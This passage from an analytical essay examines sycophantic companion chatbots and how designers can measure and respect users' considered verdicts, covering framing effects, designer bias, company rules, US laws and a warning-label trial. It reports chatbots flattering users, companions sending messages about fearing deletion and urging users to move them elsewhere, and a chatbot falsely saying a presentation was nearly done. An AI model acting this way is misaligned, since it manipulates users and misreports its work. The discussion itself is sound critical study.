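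For Ruth, this means that the chatbot's company may suit her in June, when she values calm evenings, even though in January she would have done better to get more practice at making up after arguments. Her answer in June is the better guide to how the chatbot should treat her now, but her standpoint in January is more relevant to people who are about to install it. A company could therefore respect Ruth's wish to keep the dynamic and still stop creating it in new users.

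#### Limits on how far a system may change its judge

Kanwal and Tran treat an AI system's influence on a user's preferences as unavoidable. Their "constructive alignment" relies on the judgment of the user's later self but places five constraints on that influence.

- Inner coherence: the system should not set a person's passing wants against her goals, her identity or her values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she should not regret how things went by more than a set amount.
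- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The third constraint limits the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. This distance must stay below one limit at every time step, and its sum over all time steps must stay below another. A system that won a user's approval by remaking her values would satisfy reflective endorsement but break these limits. If the chatbot had gradually convinced Ruth that a good partner never contradicts her, her contentment in June would not be enough to show that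 the chatbot met this constraint.

This is a better standard than the later self's approval alone, but designers can't yet apply it to one person. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance, where to set the limits and what the baseline should be. Ruth's baseline might be a year with no chatbot, a year with a neutral one, or a year in which her friend had not moved abroad, and nobody can observe any of these. Across a group of users, random assignment can supply the comparison. Kirk and colleagues measured a 6-point difference this way in their trial, with the relationship-avoiding versions as the baseline. Designers can therefore already use bounded influence as a rough test of products, but for Ruth they have to rely on her answers.

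### How much the wording decides

Two accurate notices can lead to different answers. Ruth might read: "In all 15 quarrels, the chatbot took your side. It heard only your version, and it tends to agree with users." Or she might read: "In all 15 quarrels, the chatbot supported you. It worked from your own account, and it usually sees things as the user does." The facts are much the same, but the first notice sounds like criticism and the second like a description of a loyal friend.

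A designer can measure how much the wording of a notice matters by randomly assigning users a critical or a favourable version. Suppose that everyone answers either "keep" or "stop", and that 40% of users who get the critical wording reject the dynamic, compared with 18% of those who get the favourable one. Suppose also that nobody who would reject the dynamic after the favourable notice would keep it after the critical one. Then about 18% of users would reject the dynamic after either notice, 60% would keep it after either, and 22% would reject it only after the critical one.

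| After the critical wording | After the favourable wording | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 18% |
| Stop | Keep | 40% − 18% = 22% |
| Keep | Keep | 100% − 40% = 60% |

So 18% of users would reject the dynamic under either wording, 60% under neither, and the other 22% only under the critical notice. The company could have accurately reported that 40% of its users reject the dynamic if it had used only the critical notice, or 18% if it had used only the favourable one.

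The method comes from economics. Goldin and Reck developed it in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) for choices that vary with a feature that shouldn't matter, such as which option is the default. In their opening illustration, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in and 65% do when they have to opt out, so the default determines the choice of 25% of customers.

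The calculation depends on four assumptions. The wording can change a person's answer but not her preference. Each person's wording must be chosen at random. People who would give the same answer under either wording must actually prefer the option they choose. And the wording must sway everyone it affects in the same direction.

The last assumption could easily fail here. Some users might react against a notice that sounds like a sales pitch and reject the dynamic only when the wording favours it. If 5% of users did this, 13% would reject it either way, 55% would keep it either way, and the answers of the other 32% would depend on the wording, but the observed figures would still be 40% and 18%. If the designer can't rule out such reactions, Goldin and Reck's formulas imply that the true share of users who prefer to stop could be anywhere from 0% to 58%. With the assumption, the range is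 18% to 40%.

About 23% of those with a firm answer (18 in 78) reject the dynamic. Applying that rate to the other 22% would narrow this further, but people who follow the wording may differ from those who don't. In data on a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default and whether they preferred to enrol.

They suggest another way to learn about users whose verdicts depend on the wording, which is to vary something that affects how easily the wording sways them but not what they prefer. A designer could give a random half of users a week to think before they answer. Suppose that the rejection rate in this half is 34% with the critical wording and 20% with the favourable one. Then 20% would reject either way, compared with 18% without the extra time, and 66% would keep either way, compared with 60%. So the extra time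 settled the verdicts of 8% of users, a quarter of whom wanted to stop. The designer would not learn what the 14% whose verdicts still depend on the wording prefer.

The comparison also needs a large enough sample. With 500 users per wording, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference is about 17 to 27 points. With 50 per wording, it is about 5 to 39 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

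#### What the method says about one user

Ruth has seen only one notice, so nobody can observe what she would have said after the other. If wording pushes everyone the same way, though, it can be inferred from some answers. If she keeps the dynamic after the critical notice, she would also have kept it after the favourable one. If she rejects it after the favourable notice, she would also have rejected it after the critical one. But if she rejects it after the critical notice, the chance that she would have rejected it after either notice is only 18 in 40, or 45%. In that case, the designer should show her the other wording on a later day. Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see two versions can itself affect their choices, so the designer should randomise the order across users.

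A consistent answer can still be wrong. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who are biased towards immediate rewards whatever the default is. They choose consistently but don't get what they prefer, and the method treats their choices as their true preferences. Similarly, if months of agreement have changed what Ruth expects from a partner, this will affect her answer to both notices equally. The calculation removes the influence of the wording but not that of the relationship. To look for the relationship's influence, a designer needs the comparisons described above, such as Ruth's answer from January or her view after a month with a different chatbot.

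### When to record "undecided"

A product that offers only "keep" and "stop" will get an answer from nearly everyone, including people who haven't decided. It should also offer "undecided" and make it as easy to select as the others. The designer also needs rules for when to record "undecided" because the evidence conflicts.

1. Record "undecided" when a user has read the account, has had time to think, and says that she doesn't know or that she both wants the dynamic and doesn't. Nobody should press her for more. "Ask me after Christmas" is a complete answer.
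2. Record it when she has seen both wordings and her answer still changes with the wording.
3. Record it when her answers on two occasions differ and nothing she has learned or tried in between explains the change. If she wanted to keep the dynamic in June, spent July with a chatbot that asks about her partner, and now prefers that one, her later answer stands.
4. Record it separately for the effect, the means and the reason, since a user may be sure about one and unsure about another.
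5. Don't record it for someone who closed the notice, never opened it or answered in the middle of a quarrel. She has not reached a considered verdict of any kind, and the record should say that she has given none. Otherwise the designer can't tell people who thought hard and remained torn from people who were busy.
6. Don't use it to overrule an answer that seems wrong. Suppose Ruth has had an accurate account, a fortnight, both wordings and her own words from January, and she says that she wants the chatbot to go on taking her side. She endorses it. A designer who suspects that the relationship has shaped her answer can note the reason for the suspicion next to the verdict and ask again later.
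7. Don't infer it from statistics. That wording decides for 22% of users is a fact about the group, and a model's prediction that Ruth is probably torn is a reason to ask her.

Every "undecided" label should have a date for asking Ruth again, which she can move or cancel. Without one, the label will tend to become permanent, and the chatbot will keep agreeing with her because nobody asked her again.

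## Where the designer's values enter and how to limit them

Suppose two designers, Miriam and Tom, each build a tool to show Ruth the pattern in her chats. Miriam thinks that couples should make up quickly after a quarrel. Tom thinks that Ruth gave in to her partner for years and has finally stopped. Both work from the same conversations, neither writes anything false, and both mean to leave the decision to her.

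| Choice | Miriam's tool | Tom's tool |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Quarrels in which the chatbot took Ruth's side | Quarrels in which the chatbot pressed Ruth to give way |
| How to describe it | "It told you that you were right every time, without hearing from your partner." | "It never pressed you to give way." |
| How much thought is enough | If she says "keep", ask again in a fortnight. If she says "stop", accept it. | If she says "stop", ask again in a fortnight. If she says "keep", accept it. |
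| What to do if she doesn't answer | Start asking her what her partner would say. | Carry on as before. |

Ruth would probably end up with a chatbot that asks about her partner if she used Miriam's tool, and would probably keep the one she has now if she used Tom's. Either way, she would believe she had decided for herself. A designer can limit this influence at each of the four choices, though each safeguard has a drawback.

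### Choosing what to look for

Tom's search would find nothing in Ruth's chats, and Miriam's would miss a chatbot that bullied people into apologising. The easiest remedy is to search in both directions, so that a tool that checks whether a chatbot sides with its user also checks whether it sides against them.

A designer can also let users name the dynamics they would want to know about, since users notice a good deal themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people had tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad or by pretending to be someone else. One person with health anxiety complained that it supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which kept the worry going. A detector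 built to count how often a chatbot takes someone's side would miss this pattern.

People may also nominate something the company would rather not look for. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants found that the most disruptive outside influence on these relationships was the company's own changes, such as a new model or a safety rule that suddenly made the companion cold. A designer worried about excessive warmth might never think to look for its sudden withdrawal.

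People can't nominate an influence they haven't noticed. Ruth, for example, would not have listed automatic agreement in June. People also tend to post about chatbots when something has annoyed or delighted them, so dynamics that do neither will get few nominations. The designer therefore still needs her own list. She should publish both lists, along with the nominations she rejected and her reasons.

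### Choosing the words

The previous section showed how to calculate what share of verdicts depends on a notice's wording. That calculation can't produce a fair wording, and a designer rarely notices the slant in words that match her own opinion. She can ask people who disagree about the dynamic to review the notice before users receive it.

Lee and colleagues did part of this by asking three moderators of AI companion communities to review their survey questions. The communities disliked the word "user", which they felt belittled their relationships, so the researchers wrote "individuals" instead. The researchers also removed some questions about how human the companion seemed from the versions for two Reddit communities, because of concerns that these questions implied AI is conscious.

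That second change shows that the safeguard can lose useful information, because the researchers no longer had those communities' answers on an important subject. Reviewers who approve of a dynamic may strike out anything that might make it look bad. Ruth's notice should therefore go to someone who likes an agreeable chatbot, someone who has given one up, and perhaps someone whose partner confides in one. If they can't agree, the designer can keep two wordings and report how the verdicts differ.

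Reviewers should examine labels borrowed from medicine and psychology most closely. Suppose a notice told Ruth, who has deleted and reinstalled the app three times in two months, that she showed signs of addiction. Some researchers would support that label. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats heavy reliance on chatbots as a potential behavioural addiction because chatbots are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little social risk. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on a study in which users described symptoms that match the established criteria, including failed attempts to quit and distress when they couldn't get access.

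Others start from attachment. Julian De Freitas, who also studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes, argues that attachment science already offers the right framework, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases where a person can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and their distress lasts or disrupts their life. The editorial calls this "a proposed distinction, not an established syndrome", and adds that a meaningful bond can support a person's life.

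The choice between these labels partly determines how everyone will read Ruth's answer before she gives it. Calling her addicted makes her wish to keep the chatbot look like a symptom, so saying "keep" counts against her, while calling her attached makes the same wish look like loyalty and taking the chatbot away seem cruel. The amount of use can't settle which label fits. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages her emotions.

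While researchers disagree, a notice can describe what happened: "You deleted the app three times in two months and reinstalled it each time." Ruth can then decide what to call it. But a few users do have a serious problem, and a plain description may not alarm them enough to seek help.

### Choosing how much thought is enough

Miriam and Tom both ask Ruth to think again only when they dislike her answer. Each could defend asking again as extra care, and a user who saw only her own notices could not discover the bias.

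To limit the influence of their own values, designers should publish the conditions for reflection before anyone answers and apply them equally to every answer. These conditions include what users are told about the dynamic, how long they have to answer, who asks the question and when it is asked again. For example, if users who answer "keep" are asked again after a fortnight, users who answer "stop" must be asked again then too.

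In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what makes a relationship between a user and an AI assistant appropriate. They borrow the three usual criteria for valid consent from medical ethics: the person has the capacity to decide, nobody coerces her, and she has enough of the relevant information. They doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day can meet this standard, because many people don't read the terms and nobody can foresee everything they will later use a general assistant for. But they also warn against asking users to make so many decisions that they tire of them.

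Published conditions are rigid, so two weeks may be too long for someone in distress and too short for someone who has confided in a companion for two years. A company can also meet the conditions without giving anyone a real chance to think. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) recall that carmakers once designed software specifically to pass emissions tests. A chatbot company could similarly send Ruth a notice on the first of the month and a question on the fifteenth, knowing that hardly anyone opens the notice. The company should therefore also publish the results, including how many people opened the account and how many changed their answer.

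### Choosing what silence means

Many people will close the notice and never answer. The chatbot must then either carry on or change, and both options favour somebody's idea of a good relationship. Ruth could settle this in advance by setting a rule such as "If you find a pattern and I don't reply within a month, stop taking sides in my quarrels until I do."

Asking users for such rules only once, at installation, works poorly because people often can't say what they want from a chatbot until they have used it. Noshin and colleagues suggest that the system ask about preferences occasionally during ordinary conversations in the first weeks. Ruth could then write her rule after two or three quarrels, when she knows what the chatbot's agreement feels like but hasn't yet had six months of it.

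Even so, many people won't write a rule, and some will outgrow the one they wrote, so the designer has to choose a default for them. She should pick one that users can easily reverse, and check who profits from it. If a company can keep the behaviour that brings people back most often whenever users don't respond to a notice, it gains from notices that nobody reads. A default that earns the company nothing removes that incentive, although it may annoy users who liked things as they were.

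### Whether the user's verdict settles the matter

So far the aim has been to protect Ruth's verdict from the designer's influence. Some philosophers doubt that a person's verdict should always be final, because it may reflect the poor circumstances in which she formed it.

Serene Khader defends a perfectionist theory of adaptive preferences, which holds that some things belong to a good life whatever the person says. She considers a preference adaptive in the worrying sense if it is incompatible with someone's basic flourishing and arose from bad conditions. She exempts preferences that would survive in better conditions, which she regards as the person's own. Rosa Terlazzo, who argued that a preference can be bad for someone at one time and unobjectionable at another, bases her theory on autonomy instead. On her account, a preference is acceptable if it has survived reflection in the light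 of better alternatives, however odd or unrewarding its object.

A man who lost touch with his friends during a long illness might now say that he prefers his AI companion to people. A designer following Khader's theory would ask whether a life without human company is compatible with basic flourishing, and whether he would still prefer the companion if he were well and had friends. A designer following Terlazzo's theory would ask whether he has had a real chance of friendship and thought about it.

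Terlazzo's approach doesn't completely keep out the designer's values, because the alternatives the man reflects on have to be valuable, and somebody has to decide which ones are. The designer therefore has to judge his options. This is less intrusive than judging his life, as Khader's theory requires, because she can add an option without telling him that he has chosen badly.

The two theories can also be combined, so that a preference needs scrutiny only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person had no alternative he could take seriously. This protects people who have considered their options, but it also means that a clinically depressed man who had seriously considered getting help and decided against it would be left alone, even if everyone around him thought the decision disastrous. Unless we accept this result, any sufficiently unwelcome choice can count as a symptom.

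Ruth's case raises no such concern. She has a partner, a sister and other chatbots to turn to, and being told after a quarrel that she was right is compatible with basic flourishing. If she endorses the pattern, neither theory gives a designer grounds to overrule her. The combined test gives a reason to offer company to the man who lost his friends and ask him again later, but it doesn't justify removing his companion.

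#### A minimum for the company

Manzini and colleagues look for a minimum standard for relationships with AI assistants and leave each person to decide what she wants beyond it. They take four values from ethical writing about human relationships.

- Benefit: there is a presumption against a relationship that never does its user any good, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- Flourishing: the relationship should leave room for her to develop over the longer term.
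- Autonomy: she should be able to act on motives that are her own.
- Care: whoever takes on responsibility for her needs should attend to them.

The psychological needs that Kirk and colleagues borrow, competence, autonomy and relatedness, could serve as a similar minimum.

Flourishing is the value most likely to conflict with Ruth's verdict. Manzini and colleagues argue that constant agreement discourages people from questioning their assumptions, and that someone used to a relationship without friction may come to expect the same from other people. But they deny that every user should want an assistant for self-improvement, which would be too much to ask even of human friendships. They want that help to be available to people who would like it. On this view, Ruth's company should offer a chatbot that challenges her, but she may decline it.

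Most of Manzini and colleagues' recommendations restrict the developer instead of the user. For example, developers should not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, and should try to limit the harm when they withdraw a service people rely on. A designer's values are most defensible in rules like these, which stop companies from profiting at a user's expense without telling adults that they may not depend on a chatbot. Manzini and colleagues justify the extra burden on companies by the imbalance of power between assistant and user. The assistant can play on a user's emotions but has none of its own, so the user's disappointment or anger can't restrain it as it might restrain a friend.

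They acknowledge that their list has its own bias. It rests on Western philosophy, and readers outside the West might put duties to family ahead of autonomy. It also starts from what people value in human relationships, but some users choose an AI because it isn't human.

### An agreed ideal of a good assistant

An AI system could compromise between overruling people and accepting whatever they say by serving the preferences they would have if they were better informed, much as ideal-adviser theories propose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as only part of a solution. This approach can correct Ruth's factual mistakes, but it doesn't determine whether to serve her earlier or later values if she has her facts right both times. The designer could average over her past, present and future selves, but would have to choose how much weight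 to give each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. They suggest that such an assistant is uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume her preferences in one situation carry over to another. It doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It respects her values, which may take priority over her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do this in part, because the people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

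This ideal is the first to take Ruth's partner into account. An assistant that respects other people would be slow to call him selfish based only on her side of the story. It could still help her feel better, and it would not have to argue his case.

Ruth may not regard the chatbot as an assistant. Manzini and colleagues observe that people switch between roles with general-purpose systems, treating the same system as a secretary in the morning and a confidant at night. A good assistant stays neutral in a quarrel, but a good friend often takes her side, and a good counsellor might do neither. A designer who declares the chatbot an assistant has therefore already made the most important value judgment, because the role has to be settled before its standards can apply.

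Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, partly so that developers don't impose their own. They warn that one powerful AI built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would more likely produce "a tyranny of creator values". A company that defined a healthy relationship for all its users would do something similar on a smaller scale. They also don't think counting votes is always fair, because a majority may not notice a harm that falls on a few. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most and, in serious disputes, perhaps giving all of it to whoever objects most strongly.

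That advice is harder to follow for relationships than for, say, insulting images. The people most affected by companion chatbots include contented users, users who regret the experience, and users' partners, and their strongest objections conflict. Negotiation can narrow the designer's freedom, but someone still has to decide whom to invite.

#### Acting on a guess about her reflective preferences

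Jones and Bergen see advantages in trying to serve what people would want on reflection, since this discourages systems from exploiting short-term impulses. But they warn that the evidence about anyone's reflective preferences is sparse and noisy. A system that acts on "a lossy representation" of them may push people towards things they don't want now and wouldn't want later, which would undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect.

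Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 300 would reject automatic agreement on reflection and 700 would endorse it. A model predicts each person's verdict and is right 80% of the time in both groups. The company removes the agreement for every user the model predicts would reject it.

| | Would reject it | Would endorse it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company removes the agreement | 300 × 0.8 = 240 | 700 × 0.2 = 140 | 380 |
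| Company leaves it in place | 60 | 560 | 620 |

Of the 380 people whose chatbot changes, 140, or 37%, lose something they would have endorsed. The company can reply that it has done more good than harm, because leaving every chatbot alone would have been wrong for 300 people and this policy is wrong for only 200. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to give as many people as possible what they would choose.

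But the company has not asked any of the 1,000. The 140 have lost something because of a judgment about their inner lives that they never saw and could not correct. The company would avoid most of these mistakes if it used the prediction to decide whom to ask first. Guessing is easier to defend when asking is impossible or a delay is dangerous, and neither is true of Ruth's quarrels.

### Users who know and approve

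Any position on the designer's role must account for people who understand a dynamic fairly well and want it. Three recent studies describe such people, though none checked whether its participants met the four conditions of the working test.

#### People who value agreement

In the forum that Noshin and colleagues studied, roughly 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5% expressed negative ones. These figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words, and they don't show how many users held each view.

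Some people who appreciated the chatbot's affirmation were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One commenter was concerned by an article about a woman going through a divorce who felt helped by a chatbot that only ever flattered her. Another replied, "You don't know her inner experience".

That reply is right about the limits of an outsider's knowledge, but the woman's relief doesn't settle the matter. Another user was sure of a project because ChatGPT praised it, then lost all motivation on learning that the praise was automatic. Before learning this, that user would presumably have approved of the praise too. Approval counts for more when people still approve after learning that the praise is automatic, and some of the people defending sycophancy clearly already knew it was.

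Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not remove sycophancy entirely. They suggest adapting it to context, and think it may have therapeutic uses under professional supervision. This is humane, but someone has to decide which users are fragile enough to need affirmation, and that decision brings in the designer's values. A system that agreed more with users classed as vulnerable would also agree most with the people whom false reassurance could hurt most. Letting users choose a supportive manner, and telling them clearly what it does, avoids having to decide who is fragile in most cases.

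#### People in love with a chatbot

Lee and colleagues combined 41,867 Reddit posts and comments with a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. None of the interviewees had set out to start a romance with an AI, and most had begun with work or creative writing. Five had human partners, and four of them had told their partner about the AI. One participant described loving a companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back".

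Some people who fell in love with a chatbot had studied how the technology works to understand why their companion behaved oddly. Several counted being "called out" by the companion as a milestone in the relationship. A designer who assumed that all such people must be deceived or addicted to praise would be wrong about many of them.

However, the study gives one strong reason for caution. Some companions produced messages about being afraid to disappear, and some encouraged users to move them to another company's service. Lee and colleagues think such messages probably motivated people to act. Under the working test, a person has to reflect in conditions that the dynamic doesn't control. Someone who decides whether to continue while her companion sends such messages does not meet this condition, however well she understands language models. The remedy is to stop the messages and ask her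 again, though she may well give the same answer.

The sample came mainly from communities that support AI relationships, so people who tried one and regretted it are probably missing. It shows that some people give these relationships their informed approval, but it can't be used to estimate how common that is.

#### People who feel more capable

For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and observed many of them at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. Their examples ranged from fixing a door to understanding a child's diagnosis well enough to question clinicians.

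These feelings persisted after serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in larger ways, including by helping her escape a religious cult.

People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela, for example, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with steady jobs and plenty of friends tended to use AI more narrowly and felt less changed by it.

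Angela is a hard case for every position. A detector for dependence would flag her quickly, yet she reports more benefit than almost anyone. On Khader's theory, her circumstances are bad enough that we should ask whether she would still rely on the chatbot if she had more support. On Terlazzo's, she may lack good alternatives to compare it with. Both theories give reason to scrutinise a woman who is grateful for what she has, and a designer who responded by restricting the chatbot would take away one of her few supports. Relying only on Angela's own judgement avoids that harm, but it also lets everyone ignore the question of why a chatbot had to replace her family.

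Her feeling of greater agency may also be partly mistaken. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains could be illusory, or could help people now but weaken their skills later. Another participant, Travis, was pleased with his improved data analysis but caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The study recruited people who used AI every day, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped because it made them feel less capable.

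A designer can respect Angela's account and still help her check it by asking what she can and can't now do without the chatbot, and whether she minds. The judgment remains hers, but she can base it on something more specific than a general sense of being stronger.

### Rules that companies write

Developers already settle many of these questions for all users in published documents about how their models should behave. Lee and colleagues cite two such documents, which they describe as meant to prevent models from "proactively [escalating] emotional closeness" (OpenAI) or from "possessing human attributes" (Anthropic).

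As described, the rule about closeness is easier to apply than the one against human attributes. An auditor could check it by searching transcripts for moments when the chatbot declares love first. It also leaves users some room, since they can still raise the subject themselves. The rule against human attributes is much vaguer. A sense of humour is a human attribute, and Lee and colleagues' participants valued it in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many of them preferred to its successor, GPT-5.

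Both rules are based on ideas of healthy use that users did not help to define. Some participants believed the restrictions existed to protect companies from liability. They responded by getting round them with code words or written instructions, or by moving their companions to other services. Lee and colleagues therefore question whether restricting companionship is the best approach.

People also evade rules that are good for them, so the workarounds don't prove that the rules are wrong. Some participants welcomed GPT-5, and one said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". But evasion limits what a rule can achieve. If a user moves her companion to a service with fewer restrictions, the rule has protected the company that wrote it without helping her.

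A published rule is still better than an unpublished one, because people can quote it, test the product against it and object to it. But the company can ignore their objections. A company that wanted its rules to carry more authority could explain what evidence each one rests on, give notice before changing it and say what would lead the company to withdraw it.

### Whether a designer can be neutral

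None of these safeguards makes a designer neutral. She still has to choose what to search for, how to describe it, when to stop asking and how to treat silence. Refusing to build the tool wouldn't avoid the problem, because Ruth would keep using a chatbot whose training rewarded agreeable answers. Even if a coin toss decided between Miriam's tool and Tom's, somebody would have chosen those two options.

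The best reply is that people can still see and challenge values that nobody can remove. Alongside Ruth's notice, the designer could publish who proposed looking for this dynamic, which wordings the reviewers rejected, what conditions apply to every answer, and what the chatbot does if Ruth says nothing. The designer should also name someone who has the power to change these things and must answer complaints.

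Ruth can benefit from the page without reading it herself, because researchers, journalists, regulators and user groups can read it for her, provided it is specific enough for them to find fault with. Sceptics can still fairly object that hardly anyone will read it, that those who complain will tend to be confident people with time to spare, and that a company can publish its values and receive comments without changing anything.

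Designers can also measure how much their own values affect the results by extending the test of two wordings to the whole tool. Miriam and Tom could each build a complete version and assign users to one or the other at random. If 35% of the users of Miriam's version reject automatic agreement and 15% of the users of Tom's do, the 20-point difference depends on who built the tool, and neither of them should announce what users "really" want. If the figures were 26% and 24%, someone who distrusted Miriam's views on marriage would have much less reason to distrust her results. The comparison can't detect a bias that Miriam and Tom share, so it is most useful when the two designers disagree strongly.

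## General warnings and reminders

The simplest way to warn Ruth about her chatbot is to show her the same notice as everyone else. A general warning needs no detector and no access to her conversations, so there is no risk of misreading a joke like "yes, O wise one" as submission. The warning might remind her that the chatbot is a program, that it tends to agree with people, or that she has been talking for a long time. New York and California already require some notices of this kind, and researchers have begun to test whether they work.

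### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's memo on a later bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It requires companies to tell users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion", as Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert*.

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human (ETO AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). A summary of an earlier draft, in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), did not limit the three-hourly disclosure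 to minors.

California has already replaced the rules for minors with SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It deletes the three-hour rule and instead requires companies that let children use their chatbots to provide usage reminders, periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, and default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). California will therefore apparently require no break reminders in the first half of 2027, unless another bill fills the gap. SB 300, which would amend the same section, could do this, but it was still in committee in July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB300*, 2026).

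New York has since gone beyond notices with a second bill, S9051B, which its governor signed on October 28, 2026. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature, including "flattery or sycophancy", for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked. It contains no duty to warn anyone, but it leaves the existing reminder law in place. The text and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) give January 1, 2027 as the start date, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives June 1. Levy quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who finds several of the banned categories broad or undefined. A company could reasonably ask when praise for a child's essay becomes flattery.

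Some companies introduced break reminders before these laws took effect. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking ChatGPT users in long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Such reminders depend on session length and give users no information about how the chatbot has been treating them. Ruth's chats after a quarrel last about twenty minutes, so a three-hour reminder would never reach her. It also wouldn't have reached the people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, where five to ten minutes a day was enough to change how much participants wanted AI companionship.

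### A trial of warning labels

The best evidence on general warnings comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited people who had been in a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed the conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. The analysis covers 2,610 people.

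Everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied the banner that stayed above the chat.

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic banner told people that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The sycophancy banner added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner added to this that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

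Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how right they had been in the conflict. They also said how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a measure of intent to repair.

The studies report differences between groups as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If d is 0.18 and one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average will have the higher score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups don't differ.

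The basic banner made no detectable difference to anything they measured. The other two changed what people thought of the chatbot.

| Rating of the chatbot | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its answers | No significant change | −0.14 |
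| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |

People who read that the chatbot might flatter them trusted it a little less but felt about as well understood by it. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they had been or on their intent to repair.

#### What the trial rules out

A statistically non-significant result does not show that a warning has no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore decided in advance that an improvement smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a banner had failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, lay below 0.15, and that it had worked if the whole interval lay above zero.

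The table applies this rule to their results. Positive numbers are improvements, meaning that people felt less sure they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship.

| Outcome | Banner | Estimated improvement | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the borderline |
| How right they felt | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
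| How right they felt | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Intent to repair | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful improvement |
| Intent to repair | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Intent to repair | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful improvement |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the rule for a failed warning, and neither involves the sycophancy banner. The researchers write that none of the labels reduced people's susceptibility to the chatbot's advice, a stronger claim than their own rule allows. The data support the weaker claim that any benefit from one of these banners is probably small.

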